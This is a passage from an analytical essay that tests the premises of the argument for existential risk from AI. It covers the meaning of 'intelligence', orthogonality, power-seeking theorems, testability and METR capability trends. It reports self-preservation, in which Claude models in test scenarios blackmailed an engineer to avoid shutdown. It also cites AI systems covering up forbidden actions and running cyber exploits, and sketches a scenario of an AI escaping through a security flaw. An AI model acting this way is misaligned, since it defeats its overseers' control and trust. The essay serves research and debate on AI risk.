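Logicians call a shift like this equivocation. An example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. The conclusion is false, since crows have black feathers. Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true. Müller and Cannon think that the risk argument has the same fault, and they set out the possible pairings in a table. The question marks in the table are theirs.

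| Sense of "intelligence" | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

The argument needs a row with "consistent" in both columns. Müller and Cannon argue that including instrumental intelligence in general intelligence does not provide one, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part, while the system that escapes our control would also have the other parts of general intelligence.

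Müller and Cannon try to repair each row in turn, beginning with general intelligence. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. The orthogonality thesis, read as a claim about general intelligence, would hold only if there were no connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Müller and Cannon think that showing this would take substantial new arguments.

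Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any human, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program optimizes its moves and has no information about anything beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has imagined a dangerous one, which works out that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival, and perhaps that killing all humans is the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine is dangerous because it considers more than chess moves. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that moving between narrow and wide views of a problem is a mark of general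 intelligence.

Müller and Cannon then return to the problem with general intelligence. They ask why a machine that can reflect enough to realize it can't win if someone switches it off couldn't reflect further and ask whether winning matters. Their example is a hugely improved Go program. Under the risk argument, the program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it apparently can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon call the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

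They consider two other ways to save the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn of existential risk should then admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards, and should defend that view of ethics. The second is to say that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to act on that insight. This claim would also need a defence, and the argument would no longer need orthogonality, because even a machine with perfect moral insight might do terrible things.

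The charge that the line is arbitrary seems the weakest part of the case. When the Go program infers that it must stay switched on, it learns something about how to win. Its existing goal gives it no similar reason to conclude that winning doesn't matter, as Häggström argued with the paperclip maximizer. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the systems people build will have goals so separate from the rest of their thinking. A system that learned from human writing might also pick up the human habit of questioning its aims.

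If Müller and Cannon are right, their version of the argument is invalid, which is the most serious possible fault but a fairly easy one to fix. The orthogonality thesis covers any level of intelligence and any goal, and the risk argument needs much less. It can use general intelligence throughout and replace the thesis with a narrower premise, that a system able to escape human control might well have, and keep, a goal that conflicts with human survival. The singularity claim could also be weaker, since even a system that might escape our control is a risk. The repaired argument doesn't equivocate, but its new premise is empirical, and the possibility of such a system doesn't establish how likely it is.

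Müller and Cannon ask whether AlphaZero is harmless because it has too little instrumental intelligence or because its intelligence is too specific to one domain. If the second answer is right, the question is whether this sort of skill spreads to other domains, which is the transfer premise again.

Müller and Cannon allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be a general superintelligence. They also suggest that notions of intelligence may lie on a continuum, and they leave open whether some technical design could fall between their two senses. They accept that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

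### One name for many abilities

Some critics think that "intelligence" is a summary of performance, like a decathlete's total score, and that talk of an intelligence explosion treats it as a cause of performance. A decathlete's total adds up the results of ten events and is useful for ranking athletes. But a high total doesn't cause anyone to clear a high bar, and an athlete who raises the total by practising the shot put hasn't become a better pole vaulter.

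Hanson parodied the idea in a blog post, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). In it, somebody discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better, then improves the theory itself, and is soon able to take over the world. The story sounds silly because "better" doesn't name any one thing. A better joke and a better army share no ingredient that anyone could discover. Hanson suggests that "intelligence" may likewise be a word for being better at mental tasks in general, and that we may be no more likely to find a theory of how to increase it than a theory of betterness.

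The philosopher Magnus Vinding applies a similar thought to machines that design machines. In *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding thinks that less would change than it appears once an AI can do any cognitive task as well as any human. The common view is that everything changes at that point, because slow humans will no longer hold up the design of smarter machines. But technological progress already depends on people working with many tools, including software whose computing abilities far exceed any human's. A chip maker such as Intel is already a team of humans and computers that uses its products to make better ones. On this view, the ability to improve technology belongs to the whole economy, so asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

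Vinding concedes that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped before, and he cites Hanson, who argues that it is likely to do so again. He bases his own doubts on trends in economic growth and computer hardware. His criticism therefore turns a question about minds into one about growth rates, and the answer is still not obvious. It also assumes that the loop has to run through the whole economy. People who expect an explosion usually have a smaller loop in mind, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The two sides disagree about how far that loop could go before it was held up by the need for chips, power stations and everything else the wider economy supplies.

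Other critics object to treating intelligence as one thing but say little about growth. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* describes it as a capacity and a resource for solving problems. Some AI systems do mathematics and others design proteins, models can hand tasks to one another, and operators can run millions of copies of each. Together they form a pool of resources in which it is hard to identify a single intelligent entity. The risk argument needs something with goals, and a pool of resources doesn't obviously have any. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking AI on a single scale, since it is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

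Yudkowsky gave a partial answer to this view in 2008. He treats the claim that something has preferences and optimization power as a hypothesis to be tested. We use some of our evidence to infer what the thing wants and some to infer how good it is at getting it, and then we predict what it will do next. If our predictions don't improve enough to justify the added complexity, we should drop the hypothesis. For example, saying that a coin "wants" to land heads adds nothing useful to saying that it always lands heads. A decathlete's total passes a test of this kind, because someone with a high total this year will probably do well next year. A summary can therefore support forecasts even if it doesn't cause anything.

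However, the forecasts are only as good as the evidence behind them. A decathlon score is weak evidence of how well someone will play chess. Similarly, a long record of success at coding supports a prediction of more success at coding, but it supports a prediction about winning elections only to the extent that success at the two has been correlated.

Even if this objection is correct, it doesn't make the risk argument invalid or empty. An author could replace "intelligence" with a list of abilities, such as scientific research, persuasion, planning and hacking, and restate the argument. Each ability would then need separate evidence. To argue for an intelligence explosion as well, the author would have to show that the abilities that improve are the same ones that produce the next improvement.

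### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further and drop the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that intelligence isn't well defined, especially in comparisons between species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They also think power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", matters to AI's impact and intelligence is the wrong property to study. They would therefore analyze AI by asking how technology has affected humanity's power. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help.

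This proposal separates parts of the outcome premise that the word "intelligence" tends to combine. An AI's capabilities are what it can do when somebody gives it a task. Its power is what it can change in the world, and a very capable AI may have very little power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a long causal chain between increases in capability and effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy the technology. At each link, somebody has to decide to buy the system, connect it to something or give it permission to act. People can therefore intervene at several points that a definition of intelligence doesn't describe.

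*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies with a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. That paper "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't well defined. It is unclear, for example, whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight. Such puzzles matter in a few borderline cases, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. In the same way, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignores this will make bad predictions about both.

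This is a good answer to the complaint that "superintelligence" has no meaning, since a vague scale can still have clear cases at its ends. It doesn't really answer the point about power. A jumbo jet is larger than its pilot by any reasonable measure, but the pilot decides where it goes. AI Futures Project would say that a vastly more intelligent system isn't like a jumbo jet, because it could influence the people meant to control it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how capability turns into power, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make explicit.

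The two camps are closer on vocabulary than their tone suggests. Muehlhauser, who defends the definition, also wants to drop "intelligence" and talk about optimization power. The ability to modify one's environment is close to the ability to steer it, though a flood modifies its environment without steering it. The camps disagree about what to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's effects will take decades to arrive even if progress in the underlying methods speeds up without limit, and that people can keep control of AI as they have of other tools. They still agree that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing, but they worry more about people using such systems for terrorism, cyberwarfare or undermining democracy, which does not require the systems to have goals of their own.

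## Which premises become true by definition and which do not

We can sort all five premises with Frege's test, by replacing "intelligence" in each with its definition and asking whether denying the result would be a contradiction.

The answer can depend on whether intelligence means optimization power alone (the raw version) or optimization power divided by resources (the efficiency version).

| Premise | Raw optimization power | Power per unit of resources |
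|---|---|---|
| Construction | Empirical | Empirical, but claims less |
| Transfer | Empirical | Empirical |
| Returns | Empirical | Empirical |
| Goals | Empirical | Empirical |
| Outcome | Nearly true by definition, if the bits count human resistance | Empirical, because it depends on who has the resources |

The construction premise is empirical on both versions, because a person can consistently deny that current methods will produce either kind of system. It is weaker on the efficiency version, because a machine could qualify by achieving a lot relative to the resources it uses, even if it achieved little in total.

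The transfer premise is empirical because a system can excel in one domain and no others, as Deep Blue did with chess. Yudkowsky's full definition requires breadth, but this only moves the empirical question to the construction premise, which is then about building a system with that breadth.

The returns premise is that more thinking, meaning more computing, more time or more copies of a system at work, brings more control over outcomes. This is an empirical claim, because someone can say without contradiction that twice as much thinking would bring hardly any more control. It is the easiest premise to misread, because "more intelligence brings more control over outcomes" sounds similar but is true by definition when intelligence means optimization power.

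### The outcome premise and human resistance

The outcome premise is close to a truism under the raw definition, but not under the efficiency definition. With the efficiency definition, the step in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from "superior intelligence" to the power to end human existence becomes an inference that these systems will have the power to get what they prefer because they get more out of each unit of resources. They might have that power, but it doesn't follow from their efficiency.

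Even the raw version needs a condition before the premise is close to a truism. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts bits against a prior that describes what would probably happen without any optimization, so an agent can score highly when nobody is trying to stop it. He illustrates the problem with the match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves a second. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. The kick would have taken far less optimization than Deep Blue's search, but Deep Blue had no way to foresee it or respond.

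So the side with more bits can lose if those bits measure success at something other than what is in dispute. The outcome premise becomes nearly true by definition only when the bits measure success at the disputed thing itself, with people doing their best to prevent it. A system far better than humanity at winning such conflicts would win, apart from bad luck of the kind that befell the sensible player in the game with the $10 notes. This condition makes the argument harder to establish, because a machine must now meet a much higher standard to count as superintelligent.

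### A less intelligent but richer rival

On the efficiency version, a made-up contest shows how the more intelligent side can lose. Suppose a machine and a group of humans want opposite outcomes, and assume the following:

- Each side examines as many plans as its resources allow and carries out the best one.
- The plans are random draws, so the best of $N$ plans is worth about $\log_2 N$ bits.
- The side with more bits wins.

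Suppose also that the machine evaluates 16 times as many plans per unit of resources, but the humans own 256 times as many units.

| | Plans per unit | Units owned | Plans examined | Optimization power | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,024 | 4 | 4,096 | 12 bits | 3 |
| Humans | 64 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 16 bits | about 0.016 |

By the efficiency measure, the machine is nearly 200 times as intelligent as the humans, but it loses to them, 12 bits to 16. Under these assumptions, the humans win as long as they own more than sixteen times what the machine owns, so the machine would tie with them if it owned 64 units.

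Dividing by resources can also make a machine count as less intelligent when it becomes more capable. In this example, a machine with 1,024 units examines about a million plans, which amounts to 20 bits and comfortably beats the humans. But its bits per unit have fallen from 3 to about 0.02, so by this measure it has become some 150 times less intelligent. A fairer comparison gives both sides equal resources. The machine then leads by 4 bits at every level, though the humans' greater resources can still outweigh that lead.

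None of the assumptions is realistic. People don't choose among random plans, and a real struggle may favour the defender or whoever moves first. The example only requires that, in the real world, resources affect the outcome as well as skill.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that when two equally intelligent parties have different resources, the wealthier usually wins. He accepted that a superior general can win with fewer troops, but noted that even a nuclear bomb in a suitcase requires a few kilograms of matter. He added that anyone who wants to talk about raw impact can talk about optimization power directly. A defender of the risk argument will answer that a clever machine wouldn't stay poor, since it could earn or steal resources, or persuade people to hand them over. That may be right, but it is a further empirical claim. In the example, the claim is that the machine could multiply its holdings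 by sixteen before anybody stopped it.

### Where the burden of proof goes

Under the raw definition, the outcome premise is almost true by definition, but the construction premise is harder to establish. The word "superintelligent" entails more, so more has to be shown before it applies to a real system.

A hypothetical forecast shows how the definition of "superintelligence" shifts uncertainty between premises. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that developers will build a system that outscores the best humans on every written test of reasoning, and a 25% chance that such a system, if it tried, could prevail over determined human opposition. Suppose also that no system that fails the tests could prevail. If "superintelligence" means passing the tests, the premise that developers will build one has a probability of 80%, and the premise that it could prevail has a probability of 25%.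 If it means being able to prevail, the first probability drops to 20% and the second rises to about 100%. Under either definition, the chance that developers build a system able to prevail is 20%.

The definition has therefore changed neither the danger nor her opinion of it. She would make a mistake only if she combined the 80% from one definition with the 100% from the other. A writer makes the same mistake without numbers when he cites impressive test results to show that superintelligence is close and then says that a superintelligence would win by definition. Müller and Cannon objected to this equivocation in a different pair of premises.

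Other definitions shift the burden of evidence in the opposite direction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* finds obvious weaknesses in identifying intelligence with processing power. If intelligence meant processing power, the construction premise would be easy to support, because chip makers keep building faster machines. The outcome premise would then need nearly all the evidence, because fast processors can't bring about any outcome until someone gives them a program and a connection to the world.

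The phrase "sufficiently intelligent" can hide the same exchange inside a single sentence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks disputes about AI risk down into separate claims. It attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that security systems have human and machine holes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. If "sufficiently" means "enough to exploit the holes", then it is true by definition that such an AI could exploit them. The rest of the claim, that the systems we rely on have such holes, is still empirical. The argument also needs the claim that developers will build an AI able to find them. Security engineers can investigate both.

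Critics who call the outcome premise empty sometimes conclude too much from that. If the premise is true by definition, it is still true, so they have to dispute another part of the argument. The definition of "superintelligence" may already include a conclusion about power, but that is no reason to think such a system is impossible, or even unlikely.

### What a lock allows

A combination lock shows why the returns premise can't be true by definition. A six-digit lock has a million codes, so opening it scores $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. Assume that the owner picked the code at random, that the solver can only enter codes, and that the lock jams permanently after 1,000 tries.

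If the solver learns only whether the lock has opened, 1,000 tries at the 1,000,000 possible codes give a 0.1% chance of success. The best possible reasoner does no better than a child who counts up from 000000, because each failed try rules out one code and gives no information about the rest.

Suppose the lock now shows after each try which digits are correct. The child can work on one digit at a time. Each digit takes at most ten tries, so 60 tries always suffice. A cleverer solver can cut the worst case to 10 by testing all six positions at once, entering 000000, 111111 and so on. Nine such tries reveal every digit, so the lock opens by the tenth. Each try can test only one value in each position, so no solver can guarantee fewer than 10 tries, and a superintelligence would do no better than a bright teenager.

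Intelligence makes no difference on the first lock and at most a sixfold difference on the second, and everyone who succeeds scores the same 20 bits. Since the definition is the same for both locks, it can't determine how much thinking achieves. That depends on what a solver can learn from the lock.

A fair objection is that a superintelligence would drill out the lock, trick the owner or guess that the code wasn't random, rather than just entering codes. If the owner had used a date of birth, knowing about people would help far more than counting through codes. A solver who suspected a date of birth would have about 36,500 dates to consider for a whole century, so 1,000 tries would give a 2.7% chance of success. If the solver could also place the birth within three years, the chance would rise to about 91%.

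The objection is right about most real locks, and it makes the same point as Kasparov's kick. But each of those routes depends on a fact about the lock or its owner, such as weak steel or a birthday used as the code, and a definition of intelligence can't establish such facts. The jammed lock doesn't prove that such limits are common either, because the conditions I assumed, such as a perfectly random code, are rare outside cryptography. We need evidence about experiments, institutions and opponents to learn how often the world gives useful feedback, and how often there is a way round when it doesn't.

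### Which goals training produces

Defining intelligence as optimization power makes the orthogonality thesis easy to accept, because optimization power can be measured against any ranking of outcomes. Häggström argues that intelligence might lead a Go machine to reject the statement "killing all humans has negative utility". Greater intelligence makes an agent better at rejecting false statements, and the statement about killing humans is false if "negative utility" means "fewer games won".

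The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The claim that a dangerous combination has a substantial chance of occurring is much stronger, and the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice is stronger still. Nearly all developers want to instil decent goals, and they might find these about as easy to instil as any others. Most capable systems would then have decent goals even though the thesis is true.

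People who expect a superintelligence to have bad goals usually argue from instrumental convergence, and here too a definition can seem to prove more than it does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is correct if power means the ability to achieve one's goals, but it doesn't follow that an agent will take as much power as it can get.

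In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the inference into claims of increasing strength. One is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The risk argument needs a still stronger claim, that these agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure he'd get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

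In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the inference with a theorem, which a simplified case illustrates. An agent can shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others. If four different values are assigned to the four states in every possible way, the highest value goes to a state reached through the room in three quarters of the assignments. By this count, the agent does better by staying switched on under most goals.

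Thorstad replies that agents don't get their values through the shufflings being counted. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping those numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, the great majority of shufflings favour some crime, but the longer list doesn't make him any likelier to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it never leaves. By the theorem, most shufflings would then favour Dreamland over both of the rooms in Turner's example. If a sensible agent wouldn't choose Dreamland just because it contains more states, counting states is a poor way to predict what sensible agents do.

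These are good objections to treating the theorem as a forecast. They leave open what values training does produce, and Thorstad aims only to show that the leading arguments fall short. Tarsney is more sympathetic. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility and assumes we know nothing about its final goals, so that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as its permutations. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but the claim often predicts little because options often can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was. The convergence claim is therefore most informative about the same systems whose existence the construction and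 returns premises have to establish.

Claims about what training produces need evidence from trained models, and Thorstad offers some. He notes that language models show a good grasp of morality. He told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do when it can act, and later experiments show how far a model's words and actions can differ.

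*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied models from the AI company Anthropic. The company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Some of them wrote that blackmail was an ethical grey area and went ahead. In three tests that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

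The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Training on a quite different kind of text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much text. It also led to better results on a broader set of tests.

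Training that closely resembles a test can therefore hide a problem without removing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

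Other results are more mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour and found that the models could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues cut one blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments with a similar method, in which the benefit faded as the tests became less like the training material. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

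Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, adds that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. An exploit on its own doesn't show whether a model has a lasting goal or just took a forbidden shortcut in one task.

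The findings support a modest form of the goals premise. Developers can't yet count on training to produce only the behaviour they want, and small changes in the training material can change behaviour a lot. The findings fall short of showing that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival. They are also evidence against the idea that good values come with intelligence, since the behaviour of these very capable systems still depends on how people trained them.

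### Empirical claims that nobody can test yet

A claim can be empirical even if no acceptable experiment would settle it. Whether a certain dose of a new drug would kill a person is a question of fact, but no doctor may answer it by giving somebody the dose. The risk argument has this problem in an extreme form. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, observe that we shouldn't directly test whether AI would cause human extinction unless we are already confident that it wouldn't. Less direct tests typically require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one.

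They therefore ask whether theory could help. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They also assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization, without claiming that one is realistic. In effect, they grant the construction, transfer and returns premises and ask about the rest.

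Their method is to ask what a model would have to contain before it could tell us anything. If somebody argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't help us evaluate the argument. For extinction risk, Kovarik and colleagues arrive at five conditions:

- The model can't treat ideas like "human" and "harm" as basic units. A game with one button for "help" and another for "harm" tells us nothing.
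- An agent must be able to alter or dismantle nearly any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, making copies of itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers didn't foresee.
- Whoever built or chose the model must have been trying to represent the real thing with reasonable accuracy.

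To prove anything, experts would also have to work out the agent's near-optimal strategies in that environment. The real world meets all five conditions but is far too complicated to solve, and the toy problems that experts can solve leave out the features that matter. Each condition seems to add complexity, so Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it is real.

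The conclusion is carefully hedged and concerns only one argument, about unlimited optimization. Kovarik and colleagues leave room for breaking the question into smaller problems that manageable models could address, and several premises of the risk argument suit that approach. They also separate their hypothesis from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes before things go badly wrong. The quantitative version is more useful for deciding what to do about a particular system.

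In a dispute that *Why They Disagree* analyzes, a critic says that arguments for existential risk have no testable content. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence of events: developers train an AI on computers connected to the internet, and the AI becomes aware of its surroundings, finds a security flaw and gets out. He expects it to prefer this to asking a human for help, because asking is slow and might alert somebody. Researchers can use an isolated network to test whether a model notices where it is running and whether it can find and use security flaws. They can't test whether an escaped superintelligence would go on to defeat humanity, so the critic is right about that final step but wrong about most of the earlier ones.

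Researchers' ability to test these premises also changes with the systems. Many checks on a model's goals depend on reading the reasoning it writes out before acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods lag behind, the goals premise will become harder to test as systems become more capable. The construction premise is less affected, because developers publish much of what their systems can do.

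## Whether current methods can build such a system

The construction premise, that current AI methods or close successors can produce a superintelligence, depends on two claims. The first is that physics permits such a machine, which calculations about hardware can support before anybody builds one. The second is that today's methods can produce it. To judge that, we need to know what AI systems can do, how quickly they improve, and whether their weaknesses shrink with more of the same training. People often add a third claim, that AI's own work on AI will carry developers most of the way there. Evidence for this claim has to show how much AI speeds up AI research and whether the speed-up lasts once researchers have used up the easy ideas.

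Almost all the evidence is about performance on cognitive tasks, so "superintelligence" here has Bostrom's cognitive meaning and doesn't refer to raw optimization power.

### What physics permits

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They then suppose that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Even at one billion operations a second, the computer comes out far ahead:

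$$\frac{10^9 \text{ operations per second}}{10^3 \text{ operations per spike} \times 10^2 \text{ spikes per second}} = 10^4$$

A machine running 10,000 times faster than a brain would do a year of human-style thinking in about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the thousand operations as the number needed to simulate a neuron down to its molecules. They also leave out the process that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

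Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation is about speed, and they set aside improvements in the quality of thought as a further advantage. But quality is harder to achieve than speed. A chess beginner given 10,000 times as long for each move would play better, but he wouldn't become a grandmaster unless he used the time to learn. They say that computers become much faster than people at a task soon after people get them to do "the right sort of computations at all". Critics dispute whether current methods can do that for every kind of thinking.

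It is hard to doubt that such a system is physically possible. Human brains exist, and nobody has proposed a law of nature that would prevent other arrangements of matter from thinking better. Even Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says his reasons for scepticism don't imply that runaway machine intelligence is physically impossible.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

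The most impressive results are in mathematics. In October 2026, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a new method for 3-SAT with no human input. This famous logic problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition names three alternatives. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new method refutes this hypothesis, which many other results in computer science relied on. OpenAI published its own refutation that month with a computer-checked proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

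In November, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed two more results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

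These results show that systems trained on human writing can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about problems whose answers nobody can check easily. With a proof checker, a wrong attempt uses only computing time, and because the checker can test each step separately, it also shows which steps are correct. Developers can use it in training to reward correct proofs and during the search to discard wrong ones. Success at such problems therefore shows that current methods can exceed human experts where the feedback is this good, but a superintelligence would also have to excel at problems with worse feedback.

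Outside mathematics, the best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. An agent with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks of this kind that take an expert five hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, or show that it could replace an employee for that long.

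In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers and their colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. They found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Forecasters who took the faster rate seriously still guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test such a model properly.

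METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon went from 110 minutes for o3 to 40 hours, about four and a half doublings, in the roughly nineteen months between o3's release and the update. At the old rate, it would have reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

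One explanation for the faster trend is that developers rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, at a pace they can't sustain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* takes this possibility seriously and describes a scenario in which progress slows in 2026 and returns to the seven-month trend in 2027. METR's figures don't show a slowdown so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

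### Whether a new method is needed

The best current case for needing a new method begins with reinforcement learning, which produced these gains and needs a score to learn from. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, this training works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

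People can train a system's judgment by grading its answers themselves, but this becomes difficult as the system approaches its graders' level. A proof checker works even on proofs its users can't understand, whereas people can reward a research strategy only if they can recognize it as good. Scoring strategies by whether they succeed would be better but slow. If this is right, more of the same training could produce systems that are far beyond us in mathematics and only about as good as their graders at deciding what to do. The outcome also depends on whether skill at checkable problems transfers to judgment.

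Evidence from ordinary work supports part of this case. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. This gap may only mean a delay, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take eighteen months at the current benchmark rate. The delay will be longer if work inside the companies improves more slowly than the benchmarks, and Naam reports that the gap has been growing.

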